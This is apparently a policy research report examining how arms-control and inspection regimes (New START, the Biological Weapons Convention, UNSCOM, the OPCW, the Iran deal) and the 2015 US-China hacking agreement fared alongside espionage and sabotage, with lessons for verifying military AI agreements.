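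The ABM Treaty survived a proven violation. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. The treaty no longer served American strategic interests, because George W. Bush's administration wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran.

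Spying was useful in the dispute over the 1987 treaty, but the need to hide it made the dispute harder to settle. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but didn't name the missile until 2017, apparently in part to protect its sources. Until then, Russia could ask what it was supposed to have done.

### New START and the SolarWinds hack

Moscow finally accepted regular inspectors on its missile bases in the late 1980s, under Mikhail Gorbachev. New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, because a satellite can count missiles but can't see how many warheads each one carries. Inspectors picked a missile and counted the objects on its nose, but covers hid the design of the warheads. The two sides exchanged data and notified each other when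 they moved weapons. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications. Both also kept using satellites under the same rule against interference.

In December 2020 the American security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, network software from the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the updates, and the hackers broke into roughly nine US government agencies and 100 companies. They reached networks at the Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration maintains American warheads. The department said the malware had affected only business networks. American officials soon suspected Russia, and in April 2021 they formally blamed its foreign intelligence service.

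New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021. On 21 January, Joe Biden's first full day as president, the White House announced that he wanted to extend it for five years and had ordered an intelligence assessment of the SolarWinds hack. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February. In April, Biden imposed sanctions on Russia over the hack and other matters but kept the treaty in place.

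This is the clearest case of an arms agreement surviving a major cyber espionage scandal, but it wasn't a hard test. The extension needed no new concessions and no vote in the US Senate, and both governments had already said they wanted it. The hackers had also only stolen information, as American agencies do, and hadn't damaged anything. If they had tampered with nuclear command systems, Biden might have decided differently.

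Russia's war in Ukraine did much more harm. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after the full-scale invasion, Moscow refused to let them resume, complaining that sanctions obstructed its own inspectors. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, though Moscow promised to keep to the numerical limits. He accused the West of seeking Russia's defeat and helping Ukraine attack strategic bomber bases, and ridiculed the idea of letting Americans inspect such bases.

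Khrushchev's objection that inspectors would help an enemy find targets had returned. But Russia had accepted hundreds of inspections in a decade when both countries were spying intensively, so espionage alone can't explain the suspension. The war in Ukraine made this old suspicion much more serious. The treaty remained formally in force for its last three years, but without inspections Washington could no longer properly check whether Russia was keeping its promise.

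New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits but Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a Russian envoy blamed the American wish to be able to expand its arsenal quickly. Both explanations concern strategic interest, with no mention of espionage.

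Replacement talks have been slow to start. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November Putin, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article in Russian state media (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that agreement does not limit any weapons. The US ambassador to NATO said that month that a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti, 2026, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*).

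### A treaty that lasted without compliance

In 1985 SIPRI suggested as a working rule that the more a violation mattered militarily, the harder it would be to keep secret, but at the time the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Moscow expanded its programme soon after signing and hid much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a factory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines.

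In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but couldn't prove them. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

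Spying may have encouraged the Soviet violation. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. If Soviet leaders believed the reports, they may have thought they were only matching American cheating. The evidence for this is thin, and the Soviet military probably had other reasons to want the weapons.

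The convention has formally survived one of the largest known violations of any arms control treaty. It has never lapsed, and no member has withdrawn. Because it had no inspections for Moscow to obstruct, the treaty had no occasion to break down. The Lima and Shenzhen commitments on AI have no inspections either.

### What military AI lacks

SALT limited objects that satellites could count, such as missile silos, which took a long time to build and stayed in one place. The nearest equivalent for AI is a large data centre, which satellites can also see. But a photograph doesn't show what its computers are doing, and a developer can copy a finished model onto a portable drive. Satellites are even less able to check a promise of human control, so in this respect military AI looks more like Biopreparat's factories than like missile silos.

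Satellite spying could also reassure the side doing it without greatly alarming the other. Photographs helped planners choose targets, but a camera in orbit couldn't disable a missile, whereas a hacker with access to a command system can use it for sabotage as well as for checking compliance. A rule against interference would be very hard to extend to hacking, since no government would promise to leave intruders undisturbed in its military networks. Encryption also makes data easy to hide. Monitoring AI through networks would therefore probably resemble the quarrel over telemetry more than the easy acceptance of satellite photography. A separate problem is how much access would prove compliance without giving away secrets.

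Rough parity made undetected cheating less frightening. By 1972 both countries had so many weapons that only an enormous violation could have changed the balance. Perry warned that American confidence also depended on the assumption that weapons technology would stay fairly stable. AI is changing much faster than missiles did, and one secretly trained model could shift the balance more than dozens of hidden silos.

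Limits also appeal less to the side that is behind. China has resisted Trump's push for a three-way nuclear treaty, partly because its arsenal is smaller than America's and Russia's, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Beijing could easily take the same view of a cap on AI training while American export controls restrict its supply of chips.

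Some of what helped arms control is still available. The United States and China both have strong intelligence services, as both superpowers did in 1972, and they could set up a private commission, possibly from the incident channel they agreed on in September. But the Geneva commission had treaty articles to interpret and disputes about launchers to discuss. A US-China commission would have little to do until the two governments agreed on limits precise enough for one to accuse the other of breaking them.

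## What happened when covert operations targeted inspectors or the inspected programme?

During the Cold War each superpower checked the other mainly with its own satellites, so neither had to trust an inspector much. Many other agreements rely on an international organisation to check compliance. Rival governments have spied through one such organisation in Iraq, tried to hack another in The Hague, and sabotaged a nuclear programme in Iran while a third was inspecting it.

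### American eavesdropping in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check compliance, but left the nuclear part to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Iraq accepted these terms as a defeated country, so this was not a bargain between equals.

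Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. According to the Arms Control Association's inspection chronology, *Iraq*, officials moved banned items away from inspection sites in 1991 and kept inspectors out of the agriculture ministry for three weeks in 1992. For four years they denied having a biological weapons programme.

UNSCOM therefore began to investigate how Iraq was hiding things, which required intelligence it couldn't gather alone. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply scanners that could pick up the radios and mobile phones of Iraqi security units, as Time reported. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, worried that this was becoming too dangerous.

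In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had been using the inspections for its own spying. Washington confirmed one operation, in which it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that the Americans gave Butler and his deputy the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. According to the newspapers, this information helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

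On 2 March, the *Washington Post* published a more damaging report, which the US government never confirmed. UNSCOM had set up a system in 1996 to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. American technicians allegedly hid antennas in this equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. According to Springer in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this differed from the confirmed operation because UNSCOM didn't know about it and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, denied knowing about it, as did Butler and his predecessor.

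CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, and that none of the intelligence gathered for UNSCOM was used to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Ritter claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it, but he didn't offer proof of all his allegations.

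American officials also argued that Iraq alone was to blame, because the same organisations guarded both Saddam and his weapons secrets. This excuse was convenient but partly true, since even an honest inspector who followed the trail of hidden documents would have learned a lot about how Saddam's bodyguards worked.

### Why the inspections in Iraq ended

The newspaper reports can't have ended the inspections, because they came afterwards. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and all remaining monitoring on 31 October. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British air strikes, and the first of the 1999 reports appeared three weeks later.

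But Iraq had suspected spying well before then. In January 1998 it stopped Ritter's team from working and called him a spy, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). Iraqi intelligence was also spying on the inspectors. It could listen to some of their supposedly secure phone calls, and it knew about the Israeli help by early 1998.

Iraq had many other reasons to resist. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said Washington opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed, which removed much of the reward for cooperating. China, France and Russia were losing patience with the sanctions, and Iraq took advantage of the split. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the Allied commission that inspected Germany in the 1920s. Both lacked intelligence of their own, suffered from quarrels among the victors, and lasted barely seven years.

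Even so, fear of spying may explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after destroying most of its banned weapons by the mid-1990s, despite the great harm this did to the country. Records that American forces captured in 2003 lend some support to the idea that Saddam was protecting the people who kept him alive. *Cheater’s Dilemma*, an article in the journal *International Security*, instead emphasises that Iraqi leaders had to decide how much of their past cheating to admit. Both explanations could be true. The antennas and scanners are not needed to explain the obstruction of 1991 to 1995, though, because Iraq really was hiding weapons programmes then.

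The reports had a clearer effect on what replaced UNSCOM. In March 1999 a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim concluded that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes but should return. Its report, *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999), recommended that intelligence flow "one-way only", from governments to inspectors, and that the UN employ more of the staff directly. UNSCOM had relied on experts whom governments lent and paid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Replaces UNSCOM; Paves Way for Inspections, Sanctions Relief*.

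In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, a new commission to be staffed by international civil servants. Eleven members voted in favour and four abstained, including China, France and Russia. China's representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorisation, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999).

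Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, when it faced the threat of an American invasion. By then, nobody had been in the country to check for banned weapons programmes for almost four years. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons in under four months, and left shortly before the invasion in March 2003. American search teams later confirmed that Iraq had no active programmes.

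### The attempt to hack inspectors in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the 1993 convention that bans these weapons. In spring 2018 it was analysing the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, an OPCW member, which denied involvement.

On 10 April four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands. They carried diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers (DutchNews.nl, 2018). According to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*, a Russian embassy official escorted them to The Hague, where they hired a car and scouted the area around the OPCW while Dutch intelligence watched. They then parked by the hotel next door. The car was full of equipment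 for what the Dutch called a "close access" hack, an attack on a network from nearby, usually through its Wi-Fi.

Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the alleged Russian cyber operation against the chemical weapons watchdog on 13 April. The Netherlands expelled four men over it but did not tell the public until 4 October. The United States and Britain also accused Russia, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*. Russia denied the accusation, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the men's visit routine.

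The Dutch published photographs and travel records, so the officers' identities aren't in serious doubt. Their purpose is less certain, because Dutch officials weren't sure that the operation was connected to the Skripal case, and the OPCW had already confirmed Britain's identification of the poison the day before the Dutch intervened. No public evidence suggests that the officers wanted to alter the OPCW's findings, although someone who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to change them.

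The convention and the organisation carried on. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24, against Russian opposition, to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, though most of them presumably didn't know about the hacking attempt yet. In November 2019, a year after the attempt became public, members agreed by consensus to put the Novichok family of nerve agents, one of which had poisoned the Skripals, under the convention's strictest controls. Russia and the Netherlands both joined the consensus.

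The Chemical Weapons Convention could easily survive the scandal over the attempted hack of the OPCW. The officers failed, and the OPCW lost nothing. The convention also has more than 190 members, so a quarrel between a few of them can't easily end it. The hack gave no state a reason to shut inspectors out. Britain had invited the OPCW to Salisbury and wanted the organisation's findings to stand.

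### Stuxnet and the Iran nuclear deal

Stuxnet was malicious software that got into the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain a nuclear reaction. Power stations need a share of up to about 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. By a common estimate, it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it.

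Iran replaced the centrifuges, kept enriching and continued to admit IAEA inspectors. But it began to link inspectors to sabotage. In September 2012 its nuclear chief alleged that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA. As evidence, he said that explosives had cut the power lines to another enrichment plant, Fordow, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit within hours.

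The Stuxnet cyberattack didn't prevent a nuclear agreement with Iran, though nobody can say whether it helped by slowing Iran down or hurt by making Iran more determined. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kg and run far fewer centrifuges. It also gave the IAEA more access than before, including to monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In return, the other countries lifted many sanctions. The deal also offered Iran training in protecting its nuclear sites against sabotage.

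In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and Iran stayed in the 2015 nuclear deal. Donald Trump withdrew the United States that May and brought back sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits.

### Separating the sabotage from the American withdrawal

| Date | Event | Enrichment afterwards | Inspectors afterwards |
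|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | Stuxnet destroys centrifuges at Natanz | Iran replaces them and expands | Keep their routine access |
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | Iran starts breaking the limits in July 2019 | Keep the deal's extra access |
| July 2020 | Explosion at a centrifuge assembly building in Natanz | No immediate change | No immediate change |
| November 2020 | Assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist | Iran enriches to 20% from January 2021 | Lose the deal's extra access in February 2021 |
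| April 2021 | Attack on the power supply at Natanz | Iran enriches to 60% within a week | No immediate change |
| June 2021 | Attack on a centrifuge workshop in Karaj | No immediate change | Can't replace their cameras until December |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | The bombing wrecks Iran's known enrichment plants | Lose all access to the bombed sites |

Iran and most outside analysts blamed Israel for the attacks of 2020 and 2021. The US withdrawal from the nuclear deal explains why Iran broke the enrichment limits, since the breaches began a year before the first of these explosions. The sabotage seems to have affected how far and how fast Iran exceeded them. Two days after the attack on the power supply, Iran announced that it would raise enrichment to 60%.

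Fakhrizadeh's killing and the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal both helped cause inspectors' loss of access in February 2021. Iran's parliament had already been considering a law to cut back inspections, and rushed it through within days of his death. But the law would take effect only if the other countries in the deal didn't lift sanctions, and there would have been far fewer sanctions to lift if the United States had stayed in.

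The blast at Karaj, Iran, is the clearest case of sabotage damaging verification. It destroyed one IAEA camera and badly damaged another, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA says its equipment in Iran was damaged in blast*. Iran then removed all four cameras. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* quotes an Iranian letter about investigating whether "the terrorists have used the agency cameras" to attack the site. Gambrell's (2021) *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* notes that Iran produced no evidence that the cameras had been used this way. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the suggestion.

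Iran and the IAEA settled the dispute in December 2021. The agency agreed to let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera while inspectors watched, and Iran agreed to let it install new cameras, the IAEA announced. Iran still withheld the footage, and the two sides never agreed on what had happened to recordings from the destroyed camera. Grossi said they were missing, while an Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the camera's memory, according to *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV.

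The Iranian record can't show whether a working deal would have survived sabotage. Stuxnet came before the deal, and the attacks on Natanz and Karaj came after the United States had left it. The only major covert operation publicly known to have happened while all the parties were in the deal was the theft of Iran's nuclear archive, which did no physical damage.

### Iran after the 2025 strikes

In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its obligations to the agency. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of preparing the ground for the attack, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September, and the next month Iran declared the 2015 nuclear deal over. Israel and the United States began another war against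 Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

As of November 2026, inspectors hadn't returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. In the latest quarter they had inspected only one plant, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA should check such material every month but hasn't verified Iran's stockpile since June 2025.

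The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran told the IAEA about just before the 2025 war. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes the IAEA's admission that it "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran told the IAEA that it couldn't discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Iran's envoy argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany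 replied that there is no technical reason inspectors can't return. Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions allow.

These strikes were open war, so they are weak evidence of how inspections fare under hacking and sabotage alone. But they make Iran's older suspicion harder to dismiss. Even if the IAEA never leaked anything, an accurate public report of where Iran keeps its uranium is useful to anyone planning to bomb it.

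### Is exploiting the inspectors worse than spying on a rival?

The three cases only partly support the expectation that states will tolerate spying on each other, as the superpowers did, but not the corruption of a supposedly neutral inspectorate.

| Case | Covert operation | Did it exploit the inspectors? | What became of the regime | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1996–99 | American eavesdropping | Yes, by Washington's own account in part | Inspections ended, and a new body replaced UNSCOM | Iraqi obstruction, a divided Security Council, air strikes |
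| The Hague, 2018 | Russian hacking attempt | It tried to and failed | Continued and tightened its rules | None needed |
| Iran, 2009–21 | Sabotage and killings | No evidence of it | Signed a deal after Stuxnet, then cut back inspections | US withdrawal and sanctions |

Iraq best supports the idea that compromising inspectors damages inspections. The eavesdropping discredited UNSCOM with governments whose continued support it needed, and the rules for its successor responded to the scandal. But Iraq had already stopped the inspections before the eavesdropping became public. Russia's attack on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague appears to be a counterexample, since Russia stayed a member in good standing, but the attack failed, which makes it a weak test. As far as anyone knows, the saboteurs in Iran attacked the programme and not the inspectors, but the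 inspectors still lost access.

A narrower claim fits all three cases better, which is that governments restrict inspectors when they believe inspections help a potential attacker. It doesn't matter much whether the belief is true. Iraq was partly right about the spying and Iran had no evidence about the cameras, yet both shut inspectors out. Nobody was threatening to bomb the countries that host OPCW inspectors over this affair.

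Even this claim rests on two cases, and in both the inspected state faced bombing by much stronger enemies. It might have restricted inspectors under that threat even if it had trusted them. Separating the effect of distrust from the effect of the threat would require a case in which a state suspected its inspectors of spying but had no reason to fear an attack, and none of the three cases meets that description.

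The three cases are the famous ones, and quieter spying on inspectors may be common. In December 2004 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had listened to phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, looking for grounds to deny him a third term. He won it the next year and the agency kept inspecting Iran, so spying on an inspectorate doesn't always wreck it.

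China and the United States have less to fear from each other's bombers than Iraq or Iran did, because both have nuclear weapons, so suspicion of inspectors might do less damage between them. Both already admit inspectors from the OPCW, which neither controls. But an inspector in an AI data centre could help a rival steal a model without any war. Both would surely want to take apart a sample of any monitoring equipment before admitting it, as Iran did with the camera.

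## Why did the 2015 US-China agreement on commercial hacking fade?

Arms control treaties and inspection regimes had to operate alongside spying, but none of them limited hacking. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to limit commercial hacking, which makes their agreement the closest precedent for a promise between rivals about AI-run hacking. Chinese theft of American trade secrets fell sharply around that time but later returned. Observers still disagree about how much the agreement contributed to the fall.

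### What Obama and Xi promised

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The agreement's wording about intent did not cover ordinary espionage. A hacker who copied the design of a jet engine broke the agreement if the files were for a Chinese manufacturer, but not if they were for China's air force. Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar cited in The Diplomat (2018), pointed out that this distinction exempted a wide range of spying. The United States wanted its own agencies to stay free to do that kind of spying. The word "knowingly" left another gap, because a government could always say it hadn't known what its hackers were doing.

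By Obama's account, the United States gave up nothing in the agreement, since it already didn't steal secrets for commercial gain. Beijing got relief from the threat of sanctions. In April 2015 Obama had signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions on China. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit to Washington. According to Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate.

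At the joint press conference, Obama asked "are words followed by actions?" and said he would still use sanctions where he had proof (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Xi admitted nothing and did not deny any specific accusation.

The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with hacking investigations. A ministerial dialogue would meet twice a year to review their responses, and a hotline would handle disputes about the requests. The Chinese participants included the Ministry of State Security, which American officials suspected of much of the hacking. The dialogue met three times by the end of 2016. These terms were more detailed than those for the AI dialogue of September 2026, since the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* don't specify which agencies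 will take part.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public measure of what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, a security company, reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Using evidence from its investigations and the products it ran for customers, it counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises between February 2013 and May 2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

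Chinese intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 active Chinese groups in 2013, but only 13 broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

FireEye's figures cover only its own customers and cases, and its monthly chart counts all intrusions active in a given month, not just new ones. With about 70 active at once and only 262 in total, many must have lasted for months. The monthly count would therefore have fallen even with a steady number of break-ins if victims were removing intruders faster. They were, to some extent. Mandiant, FireEye's investigations arm, put the median time before a victim discovered an intruder at 229 days in 2013 and 146 in 2015. But that improvement is far too small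 to explain a fall of about 90%.

John Carlin, a senior Justice Department official, confirmed FireEye's finding that attacks had become fewer but more focused, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Meanwhile, the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. A Kaspersky researcher told Reuters (2016) that one group previously attacking the American energy sector appeared to have moved on to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Beijing seems to have redirected some of its hackers, which would be compatible with its promise to Washington but would do little to reassure other countries.

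### Why did the intrusions fall?

Most of the fall in Chinese operations against American targets came before the agreement. The Cipher Brief's account of FireEye's data puts the number of active operations at more than 60 in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, around two dozen before the Obama-Xi summit and a "relative handful" after it. On those rough figures, about two-thirds of the decline came before the summit. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and didn't regard the agreement as a turning point.

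The American indictments fit this timing best. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with stealing commercial secrets, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb* (Wittes, 2015) quotes a *Washington Post* report that the PLA then quietly began dismantling its commercial spying operation and cracked down on soldiers who hacked for companies on the side. The report relied on current and former American officials, who had an interest in showing that their policy had worked.

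Military reorganisation explains less of the early decline, because the PLA moved most of its hackers into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force, only at the end of December 2015. But Xi's campaign against corruption had begun earlier and would have given commanders a reason to stop their hackers' freelancing. The two explanations may also be connected, since the indictments may have shown Xi how much commercial hacking his own army was doing. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, suggests in The Strategist that top leaders may not have known the scale of this hacking or how easily others could detect it.

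The remaining possibility is that the hackers learned to hide. Mattis (2015), in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace*, considered whether the PLA was giving up economic espionage, merely curbing its freelancers, or handing the work to the more skilful Ministry of State Security. The third scenario has held up best. Xi transferred responsibility for hacking to the ministry after a series of sloppy attacks, according to Mozur and Buckley in *China's spies for hire*, and the *Post* had already reported in 2015 that the ministry was still stealing commercial secrets. But better hiding can't be the whole explanation, because Kaspersky was seeing more of the hackers, and better hiding would have made them harder for it to see too.

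The agreement therefore deserves modest credit for the decline. The threat of sanctions and the approaching summit probably caused much of the last drop, from two dozen operations to a handful. FireEye suspected that Beijing had held back before the summit to avoid bad publicity. The agreement may have kept the numbers down for a year or two, but nobody can measure how much hacking there would have been without it.

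### The return of the accusations

American prosecutors said that in January 2016, less than four months after the summit, an employee of the Chinese security company Boyusec stole trade secrets from Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation technology. In November 2017 the Justice Department announced charges against three people at Boyusec, the first against Chinese hackers since 2014, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ reveals indictment against Chinese cyberspies that stole U.S. business secrets*. Researchers had linked the company to the Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors didn't allege that the ministry had ordered the theft, so it wasn't clearly a breach of the agreement.

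Washington and Beijing still officially supported the agreement. They had reaffirmed it a month before the charges became public, at a new Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue that Trump and Xi had set up in April 2017. That dialogue doesn't seem to have met again.

In March 2018 the Trump administration cited Chinese cyber theft as one of its grounds for tariffs. Kania found that most of the incidents the administration described predated the agreement, and concluded in *Careful what you wish for* (CNAS, 2018) that there was "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke its terms. The agreement's ban on "knowingly" supporting commercial hacking may even have encouraged Chinese agencies to work through people they could disown.

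According to Geller, the United States had avoided directly accusing China of a breach for some time. In November 2018, however, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had eroded "over the past year", C4ISRNET (2018) reported. Joyce also said that the question wasn't black and white and that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters. Both claims could easily be true if China was now committing fewer but more valuable thefts.

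On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department charged two members of APT10, a Chinese group that had hacked companies that run other companies' computer systems. American officials said the hacking violated the 2015 agreement. But the administration held back sanctions to protect its trade talks with Beijing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted as Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. Washington therefore did not carry out the threat of sanctions that had helped produce the agreement, even though it thought China had broken it.

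### Cheating, a trade war or a bad dividing line?

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the hacking resumed. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have agreed only because it was already planning to move the work from the PLA, whose hacking was easy to detect, to stealthier intelligence agencies. Or it may have honoured the agreement for a while, then lost interest as relations with Washington worsened.

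The trade war began too late to be the original cause. Joyce traced the erosion to late 2017, and the first large American tariffs on Chinese goods took effect in July 2018. The worsening relationship probably better explains why nobody repaired the agreement. China promised restraint in 2015 to avoid punishment. By the end of 2018 it faced tariffs, investment restrictions and indictments anyway, so it had little left to gain by holding back.

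The line between commercial and security espionage was a weakness in the agreement from the start. FireEye described one group that stole files on navigation software from an American technology company. The files could have served a missile programme or a mapping business equally well, and FireEye said it couldn't classify such thefts without seeing how the thieves used the data. The distinction was also an American one. Kania notes that China's official idea of state security includes economic security, and that in 2012 a Chinese state oil company asked military intelligence for information on American oil and gas companies to help it in negotiations.

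China probably did cheat, but it's hard to say how much because the agreement drew no clear line between commercial theft and other espionage. That ambiguity gave Chinese agencies a plausible excuse for stealing and let American officials announce a violation without having to prove one. Christopher Porter of FireEye told Geller that the agreement "definitely worked" but set "a narrow norm" that Beijing kept working around. Cyber persistence theory would predict this kind of erosion, but it has more trouble explaining the two years of relative calm.

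Neither government has announced that it is leaving the agreement, so the agreement formally survives, but compliance faded after about two years. It may still have been worthwhile, because the United States gave up nothing and had less theft for a couple of years. Several arms control treaties were also useful before they lapsed, according to a Wilson Center paper in favor of a US-Russia cyber treaty.

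### A hotline, a set of norms and a list

Washington also tried a different kind of arrangement with Moscow. In June 2013 Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to exchange warnings about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled nuclear arms control messages, and to set up a direct line between senior White House and Kremlin officials. On 31 October 2016, a week before the US presidential election, the Obama administration used the message system to warn Moscow against interfering. By then Russian hackers had long since stolen the emails of leading Democrats, and most of the damage was done. The system delivered the warning, but it could not give Moscow a reason for restraint.

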